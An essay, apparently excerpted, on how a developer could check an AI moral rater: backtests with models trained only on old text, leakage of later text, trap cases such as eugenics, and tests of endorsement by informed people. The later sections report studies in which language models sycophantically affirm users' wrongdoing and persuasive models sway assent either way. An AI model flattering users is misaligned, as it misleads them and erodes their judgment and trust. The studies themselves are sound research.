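A rater can respond sensibly to arguments and still start from the wrong values. A track record might reveal this, because badly wrong values should eventually produce verdicts that look like mistakes. Goldman uses a solar eclipse to explain how a novice can rely on a track record. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. An astronomer could calculate the answer, and anyone there will be able to check it that day. If someone repeatedly gets such claims right before novices can check them, a novice can later infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even without learning how it works. Goldman adds that people trained by a proven expert probably share the expertise, so a few good records can support trust in many others.

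Moral history seems to offer similar cases. In 1750 most educated Europeans accepted slavery, and in 1850 most thought women should not vote. Hardly anyone defends either view now. A rater that rejected both views using only what people knew at the time would seem to have recognized mistakes before most people did.

### Is abolition a moral eclipse?

McGrath objected that anyone who scores a moral track record has to rely on moral judgment. People who know no astronomy can check a predicted eclipse by looking, even if they bet against it, but no one can observe the wrongness of slavery in this way. People today judge slavery with values they learned in societies that had already abolished it. If the slaveholding states had won the American Civil War and kept slavery, many of their citizens might now find it just as obvious that slavery is permissible.

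Some old moral disputes involved factual predictions. Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would not work without compulsion, and opponents of votes for women predicted that political quarrels would break up families. Later observers could check these predictions without first deciding whether slavery was wrong or women had a right to vote. A developer can score a rater's factual predictions separately from its moral verdicts. A good record on the predictions supports the verdicts that depend on them, but it doesn't show whether the rater gives everyone's interests the right weight.

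### Running a backtest

Before any rater answers, the developer chooses past controversies that divided informed people and that later opinion settled. Each case needs a date when the outcome was still open, such as 1912 for votes for women in Britain. The rater may use only text written by that date.

The wording of the question must not give away the answer. A reader in 1912 would have understood "Should Parliament give women the vote?" but not "Is it sexist to deny women the vote?", in which the word "sexist" already condemns the practice. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) show how to adapt real questions from the past. They chose 12 items from old opinion surveys that people before 1930 would have understood and that contained no explicit moral vocabulary. A 1936 poll, for example, had asked whether people approved of a married woman earning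 money if her husband could support her. They turned this into an unfinished sentence about such a woman taking a paying job, with one blank for a verdict and another, after "because", for a reason.

The developer then asks each question several times, each in a new conversation, and records the verdicts. These first verdicts may only repeat the most common opinion in the model's training text, so the rater then considers the arguments available at the time and answers again. If reflection moves the rater toward the later view more often than away from it, its reasoning may be adding something beyond that opinion.

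Finally, the developer compares the rater's verdicts with those that later opinion vindicated and with those of informed people at the time. A reliable rater should outperform those people. Millions of people already supported votes for women in 1912, so a rater that agreed with them would not have been far ahead of contemporary opinion.

### Why current models cannot take the test fairly

A current language model has been trained on text describing how these controversies ended. The developer can tell it to answer as if it were 1912, but Yakura and colleagues warn that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears on the question only indirectly. The model might avoid mentioning the 1918 law that gave some British women the vote and still treat the arguments against women's suffrage as the losing side's.

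Showing the model examples of old writing doesn't help much either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found this method generally ineffective even for reproducing a period's style. Training a model further on a few hundred examples worked better, but human readers could still tell its writing from real period writing. Even a model that reproduced the style perfectly could still express present-day opinions.

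A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the backtest has 12 independent cases with two possible verdicts each. A rater that is right 80% of the time gets all 12 right with probability

0.8¹² = 0.07

An imitator that repeats present opinion gets all 12 right every time, while a judge who is right 80% of the time gets all 12 right only about 7% of the time. The imitator is therefore about 15 times as likely to get a perfect score. If 20 of a developer's 100 raters are right 80% of the time and the other 80 are imitators, about 81 raters will get perfect scores, and only one or two of them will be good judges. A perfect score thus lowers the chance that a rater is a good judge from 20% to less than 2%.

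The same perfect score would be strong evidence for the good judge if the only alternative were guessing. A rater that tossed a coin would get all 12 right about once in 4,096 attempts, so a perfect score would favor the good judge by about 280 to 1. The value of the backtest depends almost entirely on whether the developer can rule out that the model is imitating present opinion. A lower score doesn't rule this out, because an imperfect imitator will also make some mistakes.

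### Models that have read only old text

A developer could instead train a new model only on text from before the chosen date. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such models "vintage" in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which compares these tests to backtesting in finance, where traders check how a strategy would have performed in past markets. For example, a developer could ask a model trained only on text up to 2019 to forecast the course of the pandemic.

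Two of the largest such models appeared in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913.

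These dates limit which controversies researchers can use to test the models. Both are too late for a backtest on abolition. Women could vote in Britain and the United States by the end of 1930, so talkie's training data covers the end of that dispute too. Researchers could test talkie on racial segregation, colonial rule or the laws against interracial marriage. They could test TypewriterLM on votes for women in Britain, although New Zealand had granted them in 1893. A fair test on slavery would need a model trained on nothing written after about 1780, and far less text survives from before then. TypewriterLM's collection starts in 1700, but most of it comes from the nineteenth century.

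The surviving text is also a skewed record of what people thought. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and enslaved people and factory workers wrote few of those. Evans pointed out that later generations choose what to preserve according to what they care about. If librarians kept more abolitionist pamphlets than defenses of slavery because abolition had won, a model could learn which side won from the proportions, even if every document were genuinely old.

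It can also be unclear whose opinions such a model's answers reflect. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark in which models answer as, for example, an Indian historian in the 1920s. It was motivated by the concern that a model trained on old text may still struggle to answer from any specific point of view. A developer who wants to compare the rater with informed people of 1912 can't assume that the model's ordinary answers reflect those people's views.

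### How later text gets in

It is hard to keep later material out of a collection of old text. Scanned books may have the wrong date in the catalogue, or a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still list laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. The current version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

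Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. By the looser of two scoring standards, talkie gave a correct account of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The rates for later events understate leakage, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events before its cutoff will also fail to recall most of the later ones it has read about. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as events from before its cutoff, about 3% of later events have leaked.

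Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue that dated some long-running publications by the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could so count as text from before 1913. The leak about the Civil Rights Act is especially damaging for a moral backtest, because the Act settled one of the controversies a developer would most want to include.

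Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, shows how much careful screening can achieve. He trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and searched the collection for words that could only come from later text, such as "Gestapo". The search needed many exceptions, such as "Stalin", which appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Even so, later text made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection by size, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

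A translation like that could bring later attitudes into a collection without mentioning any later event, and a moral backtest is most vulnerable to this kind of leak. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model undetected, because finding them requires prompting the model for particular answers and judging each one.

Later values can also enter a model after it has finished learning from old text. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it on material such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The grades were for following instructions, but a modern model may also give higher grades to answers that reflect modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training made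 talkie's behavior less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose practice answers could contain only words from an old source passage and common function words such as "the" and "this".

A developer should therefore run the backtest on the model before and after its conversational training. If support for a reform appears only after that training, it may have come from Claude.

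### What researchers have asked these models

Yakura and colleagues asked 240 participants to predict how an AI model would complete four of the sentences about moral questions. About half worked with talkie and the rest with GPT-5.5. Beforehand, both groups believed that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. This perceived gap shrank from 0.80 points on a seven-point scale to nothing in the talkie group, but only from 0.61 to 0.54 in the GPT-5.5 group.

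The experiment shows that contact with old opinions can change how people see the past, but not whether talkie is a good moral judge or even represents its period well. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that interacting with such a model does not establish what people of its period believed. To choose the answers that participants had to predict, they also sampled each model many times, discarded incoherent or circular answers, and favored the most common position. That is sensible for a prediction game, but a backtest must include every answer.

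The most relevant experiment would test whether a model trained only on old text reaches later moral conclusions by reflecting, but nobody appears to have published one. Present models are probably too weak for it. On hard grade-school science questions, mostly with four options, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while guessing would score about 25%. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on old text could write correct programs when given examples, but only single lines or slight changes to the examples. If talkie still approved of segregation after reasoning about it for many pages, the reason might be that it can't follow a long argument.

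Their first answers will often also reflect the prejudices of the period. Kocur warns that his Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. A backtest needs a model that can reason its way out of such opinions when there are good grounds to, and that has not learned the answer from later text.

Evans suggested in the talk that, to save money, a developer could train one model on text up to a given date and then continue training it along two branches, giving later text to only one. This would also make a good control. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available modern model differs from talkie only in its cutoff. The developer could have both branches reflect on segregation. If they condemn it equally often, later text is less likely to explain the verdict. If only the branch with later text condemns it, that text probably supplied the answer.

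### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made the first large attempt to measure whether a model can anticipate moral change. They worried that AI models would reinforce present opinions and so slow moral progress. They collected text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to produce 18 models, one large and one small for each century, to stand in for the people of that time.

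Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and trained it further on old text, so their models are not vintage models. They also used a modern model to clean the documents and put older English into modern English. They acknowledge that their models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

Their prediction test measures values with thousands of questions, which they reduce to 19 numbers per model. A training method receives the preferences of one century at a time and produces a new model after each. The test then compares that model's values with those of the century models, including later ones. For each century, the model earns its highest similarity to that century or any later one:

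score = sum over centuries m of the highest similarity to any century k ≥ m

If there were only three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the first, second and third would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. A model with the same similarities in reverse order would score only 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6, because its 0.9 is for the first century and counts once instead of three times. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but this formula treats later values as better by construction. If values got worse in some century, a model that anticipated the decline would earn extra points.

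The best method, which retrained the model on each century's preferences as they arrived and made no explicit predictions, scored 31.683 out of a possible 45. Methods that extended past trends into the future scored slightly lower with the same training technique, at 29.8–31.3. With another technique, one way of extending trends scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for retraining alone. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Even a perfect score would show only that a method could forecast what people would come to believe, which does not require judging who is right.

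### Reforms that people came to regret

A rater could do well on a list of famous reforms by always siding with the reformers. A model trained on old text could also learn a more specific trend and extend it, favoring abolition and votes for women without weighing any arguments. Leach and colleagues (2023) studied one trend of this kind in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment*, which examines how the association between words for moral concern and words for people, animals and nature has changed over time.

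The developer can catch such a rater by including reforms that people once thought enlightened and now condemn. The best-known example is eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. In the early twentieth century many scientists, doctors and social reformers considered it humane and modern. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Catholic writers were among the most persistent opponents, so a rater that always sided with science and reform against religious tradition would have been wrong about eugenics.

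Eugenics should not be the only trap, because a model could learn that one exception. Reformers in the United States and Canada also took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools, believing this would give them a better life. The table shows how often four kinds of rater would get at least 10 of 12 independent cases right.

| Rater | 12 reforms people now approve of | 8 such reforms and 4 traps |
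|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 56% | 56% |
| Tosses a coin | 2% | 2% |
| Always sides with reformers | 100% | 0% |
| Repeats present opinion | 100% | 100% |

Trap cases such as eugenics, a reform movement that was later condemned, expose a rater that always sides with reformers. A rater that repeats present opinion still passes, because present opinion also condemns eugenics. Only removing text written after the period being judged can prevent this.

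A trap case also lets the developer examine the reasons for a verdict. A rater in 1925 could have objected that eugenicists had poor evidence that poverty and "feeble-mindedness" were mainly hereditary, and that the people facing sterilization had little say in the matter. A rater that opposed sterilization for these reasons was responding to faults in the case for eugenics, whereas one that merely disliked change would probably have opposed votes for women too.

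The cases in the table are less independent than they appear. Abolition, votes for women and civil rights all extended rights to people who had lacked them, so a rater that has learned that general idea can judge all three correctly. The same people also often campaigned for more than one of these causes. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, for example, were abolitionists before they organized the 1848 convention on women's rights at Seneca Falls.

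The formula for effective votes gives a rough sense of the loss. If a rater's results on any two of the 12 cases have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 2.8

independent cases. On three independent cases, the good judge gets a perfect score 51% of the time and the coin tosser 12.5% of the time, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 280 to 1. The correlation is invented, but adding cases of the same kind would not help much. The developer needs disputes with different structures, such as whether lending money at interest is wrong, how to treat prisoners, or when a war is justified.

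### Who decides that history vindicated a judgment?

The developer uses present-day opinion to decide which past judgments were correct, so a judgment can count as vindicated merely because its supporters won. The developer needs a reason beyond present agreement to think a change was an improvement. Several philosophers have tried to identify moral progress by how a change came about or what problem it solved.

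In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that reasoning leads people to widen their moral concern. Someone who has to justify an action to their group needs to give reasons that treat everyone's interests alike, because the others have no reason to accept "it benefits me". Once a group reasons this way, someone can ask why its interests should count for more than those of outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. On this view, the end of slavery was progress because slavery's defenders could not give the people they enslaved an impartial justification for it.

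Singer's account gives the developer a reason to count abolition as a correct answer that doesn't depend on which side won. But it assumes reasoning well about morality means reasoning impartially. Someone who thinks special loyalty to family or country is a basic duty won't accept that every expansion of the circle of moral concern is an improvement. Singer also thinks the circle should include animals. A developer who adopted his account could score a rater on past disputes about animals, but would already have taken a side on factory farming.

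In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human moral psychology is flexible and responds to the conditions people live in. When people feel threatened by disease, violence or scarcity, they tend to exclude outsiders. In safer conditions, they can develop a more inclusive morality, but false claims that outsiders are dangerous can reverse it. This account fits eugenics well, since eugenicists described poor and disabled people as a biological threat to the nation.

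Buchanan and Powell also recognize kinds of moral progress that don't involve widening the moral circle, such as no longer condemning harmless behavior. A developer could use their account to choose cases in which opinion changed as people became safer and better informed. The developer would still have to assume that fear distorts moral judgment more than comfort does. A critic could reply that comfortable people lose sight of duties that hardship makes obvious.

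In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats morality as a tool that people developed to deal with failures to respond to one another's needs. He counts a change as progress if it deals with those failures better, so he doesn't have to say where progress is heading. Medicine can similarly progress by curing diseases without anyone first defining perfect health. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher asks whose complaints a society has ignored, and whether informed people would find those complaints justified if everyone affected joined a discussion and tried to understand one another.

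Slavery clearly fails this test, because enslaved people had complaints that slaveholders refused to hear. The test is less useful for evaluating a simulated ideal judge, because the imagined discussion is also an idealization. It closely resembles the panel of people from many cultures that a developer might already be simulating, so the developer would be checking one ideal judge against another without knowing what either would have said.

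A developer can restrict the backtest to changes that count as progress on all of these accounts, although none of them supplies an answer key that everyone must accept. The abolition of slavery and votes for women would remain, but few other changes would, and the backtest would exclude most disputes like the ones a developer needs help with.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed yet

People today may be wrong about some moral questions they consider settled. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that they are probably taking part in some great wrong without knowing it. One reason is that most past societies did terrible things that their members thought acceptable, and those members were no less confident than people are today. The other is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them,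 what it owes them or how to weigh one duty against another. If a society had an independent 90% chance of being right about each of ten such questions, its chance of getting all ten right would be only about 35%.

If present opinion is wrong about one of the 12 cases in a backtest, a flawless judge will score 11 and the rater that imitates present opinion will score 12. The rater that is right 80% of the time can then get a perfect score only by being right about the other 11 cases and wrong about that one, which happens with a probability of 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 = 0.017. A perfect score would therefore favor the imitator over this rater by 58 to 1. A developer can reduce this risk by using only the cases whose verdicts are most certain, such as slavery, but a rater that gets those right may still share all the errors of present opinion.

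*token and taboo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to find such blind spots directly. Its prompt asks models to name present moral taboos that may deserve questioning and that no large group already questions openly. The author ran it ten times on each of five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models often named genuine taboos, but the author decided what counted as genuine, partly by asking whether breaking the taboo on Twitter would feel uncomfortable. The post also notes that a model can list taboos without being able to tell which ones are irrational, and there is no answer key yet for checking its suggestions.

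A developer could record a rater's verdicts on present controversies and let later generations judge them, much as an astronomer builds a track record from predictions. This rules out leakage, because no text from the future exists. But it may take a century, and the rater, unlike an astronomer predicting the moon's position, could influence the result. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that people's opinions shift when they work with an opinionated language model. If a rater's labels train models that millions of people consult about what to eat, and most of those people eventually condemn factory farming, the rater may have caused their agreement.

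## Endorsement by informed humans

A developer who can't wait for later generations can ask people today. Their first reaction to a contested verdict is a poor check, because the simulated judge is supposed to be better placed to judge than they are. They can become better placed by learning the relevant facts and thinking for a week. If most of them still reject the verdict after that, it is a reason to doubt the verdict, and if they come to accept it, that may be a reason to trust it.

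Suppose the verdict is that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. The developer recruits several hundred people and records their opinions before they read anything. Participants then receive the verdict with the rater's reasons, a briefing on how farms keep chickens and how one purchase affects production, and the strongest available argument that the purchase is permissible. They take a week to think and meet in small groups to discuss it. Each person then says in private whether they accept the verdict. A short quiz on the briefing shows who is informed, because someone can read it and still think factory-farmed chickens live outdoors.

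### Choosing the people, the facts and the question

A panel of farmers and a panel of vegetarians would probably give different answers. Even a random sample of the public may not be neutral, because most of its members eat meat and so have a stake in the answer, while the chickens, whose stake is larger, can't be included.

The briefing is just as hard to make neutral. A table of mortality rates and a film shot inside a chicken shed can both be accurate. Firth's ideal observer would vividly imagine what the animals go through, so on his account the film supplies something the table leaves out. A farmer might call the film manipulative and ask for one about a family losing its farm. The developer can have people from both sides approve every statement in the briefing, but they will agree more easily on which statements are true than on which subjects deserve a film.

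The developer also has to decide whether to tell participants that a model produced the verdict. People may judge the same reasons differently when they know, so it makes sense to tell half of them and compare the two groups' judgments.

Finally, people can endorse a verdict or only the method behind it. Someone can accept a court's authority and still think it decided a case wrongly. Similarly, people might approve of a rater that considers everyone affected by an act, yet reject what it concludes about chicken. If they endorse only the method, the rater can still reach verdicts they disagree with. But people often can't foresee where a method leads, and some who approved of considering "everyone" may not have realized that this included chickens. The developer should show people a sample of the method's verdicts, including unwelcome ones, before asking for their approval.

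### How people rate a model's moral advice

Most of the evidence comes from much quicker judgments. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that a model had written some of it. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which might explain part of its lead.

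Laypeople might miss flaws that an expert would notice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore also recruited business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column that appeared after GPT-4's release, and showed the model one of his replies so that it would match his style. When participants rated one piece of advice at a time, their usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When participants chose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for laypeople, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students, but only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant.

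These results show that GPT-4 can write advice that people find as useful as a professional's, but they are much weaker evidence that the advice is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, objected that a quick reader might struggle to accept an answer Appiah had thought about at length. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the comparison, told the magazine that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery, since a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

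An earlier study may have the same problem. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that the model's style produced this result. A developer could test this by having one writer put both sets of reasons into the same style and asking people to rate them again.

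### What people think of the source

Knowing the source somewhat lowers people's ratings of a model's advice. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group, before it read any advice, whether it would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. This group chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice, labeled with their sources, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

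The large jump from the first group to the second may not show that good advice overcame people's distrust, because the two groups answered different questions. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the 7-point gap between them is a fair measure of how much the label counted against the AI.

People can often guess who wrote an answer even when the source is hidden. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed participants justifications for moral choices, some written by people and some by two old GPT-3.5 models, and asked who had written each one. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. In dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Overall, though, they agreed less with answers they believed came from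 an AI, regardless of who had written them.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but people could instead be assuming that an answer they like came from a person. Randomly labeling the same answers "human" or "AI" would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A bias against AI makes a good rater look worse than it is, but sycophancy can make a bad one look better. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, regardless of the merits. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes one test on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. On average, the models told these writers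 that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as unjustified and unacceptable for the other half. People who talked to the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

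Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they called both versions objective at the same rate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that telling people the advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because the second version of GPT-4o had instructions to disapprove of whatever the user had done, and some users may have marked it down for being unfair. But the result is still a problem for the endorsement test. Most people buy meat, so a verdict that condemns the purchase implies that they have done something wrong. If participants endorse 60% of a reliable rater's verdicts and 70% of a flatterer's, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, and is a reason to trust the rater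 slightly less.

The developer can reduce this effect by asking people about conduct in which they have no stake. People who have never eaten foie gras can think more calmly about whether it is wrong to buy it than about whether it is wrong to buy the chicken they eat for dinner. If they accept the rater's reasoning about ducks but reject the same reasoning about chickens, and can't point to a relevant difference, self-interest may explain the rejection.

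### Group statements and the Habermas Machine

Researchers have tried to get more considered judgments by letting people respond to one another. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system trained to write statements that a divided group could support (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate rules are those that everyone affected could accept after a free discussion.

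*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the procedure, in which up to five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winning statements. The members rank these, criticize the top-ranked one, and then choose between it and a revised version. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

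The 5,734 participants preferred these statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also changed their views, and groups ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues found the same in a demographically representative sample of the British public. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

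The Habermas Machine selects statements for high endorsement, so getting it shows that the system works but not that its statements are right. A group can also find common ground by avoiding the disputed question. Nearly everyone could sign a statement that animals should not suffer needlessly and that families should be able to afford good food, but it would leave open whether buying the chicken is wrong. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

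The participants were not especially well informed either, because the designers deliberately chose not to address the quality of people's information. The same essay suggests adding an AI assistant that supplies vetted facts, much as experts testify to citizens' assemblies. It also proposes a way to include more people. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground within each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level and see where an objection had disappeared.

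### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked people which values are wiser instead of which statement they could all accept. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let them choose from three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

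A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what to pay attention to when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what had mattered to them then. It then summarized the answers on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another helping her find someone with more life experience to talk to.

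GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. By "wiser", Klingefjord and colleagues meant that the new value clarified what had been important in the old one or balanced it against other concerns. When a majority of participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, in which each value was supposedly wiser than the one before.

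They used PageRank to find the wisest values. Google developed this method to rank web pages, and it gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. An arrow likewise counts for more if it starts from a value that many people had judged wiser than others. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose toward the top as more participants voted, although nobody had designated these women as experts. It slipped slightly when values were ranked by direct votes alone.

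Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants where their own value had ended up in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. This makes it somewhat easier for people to accept a result they would not have chosen. But they had approved a position in a graph after a median of 15 minutes, and had not yet seen how a model trained on the graph would behave. A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), recommends this way of representing values for institutions as well as AI systems. It also says that the graph can identify a group's wisest values, which is true only if a majority that has just read GPT-4's stories can recognize wisdom.

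### Students who studied the ethics of meat

An experiment on the running example came closer to giving people information and time. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 philosophy students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

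Afterward, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. So at least some students acted on what they had learned, which is better evidence of endorsement than a survey answer.

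*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that agreement rose from 37% to 54%. Half the students also watched footage of factory farms, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. Whether people see a film or a table of figures may therefore matter less than one would expect, at least once they have read and discussed an argument.

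In the first experiment, most of the students who had studied meat still did not agree that eating it was unethical, so the verdict fails if the developer requires a majority. It does better if the developer compares the two groups, because agreement was 14 points higher among these students than in the other group, which suggests that learning more leads people toward the verdict. But the article argued against eating meat, and no group spent the same time on an equally good defense of eating it, so the difference may come from hearing only one side.

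### Veto or persuasion

If people can veto every verdict they dislike, the rater can never correct them, so it adds nothing on the questions where a better judge would be most useful. If the rater can argue until people give in, their agreement may show only how persuasive it is.

Suppose the rater disagrees with most people on 30 questions and is right about 18 of them. People would miss 18 corrections if they rejected all 30 verdicts and take on 12 new mistakes if they accepted them all. If they instead deliberate and accept 60% of the corrections and 30% of the mistakes, they adopt about 11 corrections and 4 mistakes. Then 75% of the verdicts they accept are right, compared with 60% of those the rater proposed.

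So endorsement can be useful even if people are far from perfect judges, as long as they accept good verdicts more often than bad ones. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The developer can't measure these two rates directly, because nobody knows which 18 verdicts are right. But an experiment can measure how much people's assent depends on which verdict the system defends.

### Arguing for the opposite verdict

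The developer randomly divides participants into two groups. The same system tells one group that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and the other that it isn't, and defends each verdict as well as it can. Both groups get the same facts and the same amount of time, and each reads the case against the verdict it was given.

Suppose 70% of the first group accept that the purchase is wrong, and 65% of the second accept that it is permissible. A developer who ran only the first half would report that a large majority of informed people endorsed the rater's verdict. Since the groups are random samples of the same population, at least 70 + 65 − 100 = 35% of people would accept whichever verdict the system defended. The table shows this minimum for three invented results.

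| Accept "wrong" when the system defends it | Accept "permissible" when the system defends it | Would accept either, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 85% | 15% |

If people accept right verdicts 70% of the time and wrong ones 65% of the time, one person's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, which would raise a 50% chance that the verdict is right to 52%. If 500 people judged right verdicts and another 500 judged wrong ones, the 5-point difference would be within the margin of error of about 6 points.

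The second result in the table is much better evidence that people are responding to the case for the verdict and not just to whoever presents it. The third is ambiguous, because most participants probably thought eating meat was permissible before they began. Another group that reads only the facts would show how many people already held each view. The system may also be better at defending one side, perhaps because its training data contained more essays supporting that side. Committed human advocates should therefore be allowed to improve both cases.

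Cheng and colleagues came close to running this control in another of their experiments on sycophancy. They asked 804 people to imagine they had written a Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong. Some then read GPT-4o's original response, which said they were not in the wrong. Others read a response saying they were, which GPT-4o had written in the same style using a human commenter's arguments. The response people read strongly affected how they judged their own conduct. The reported difference implies that their average rating of it was about 3.3 out of 7 after the critical response and 5.3 after the favorable one, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

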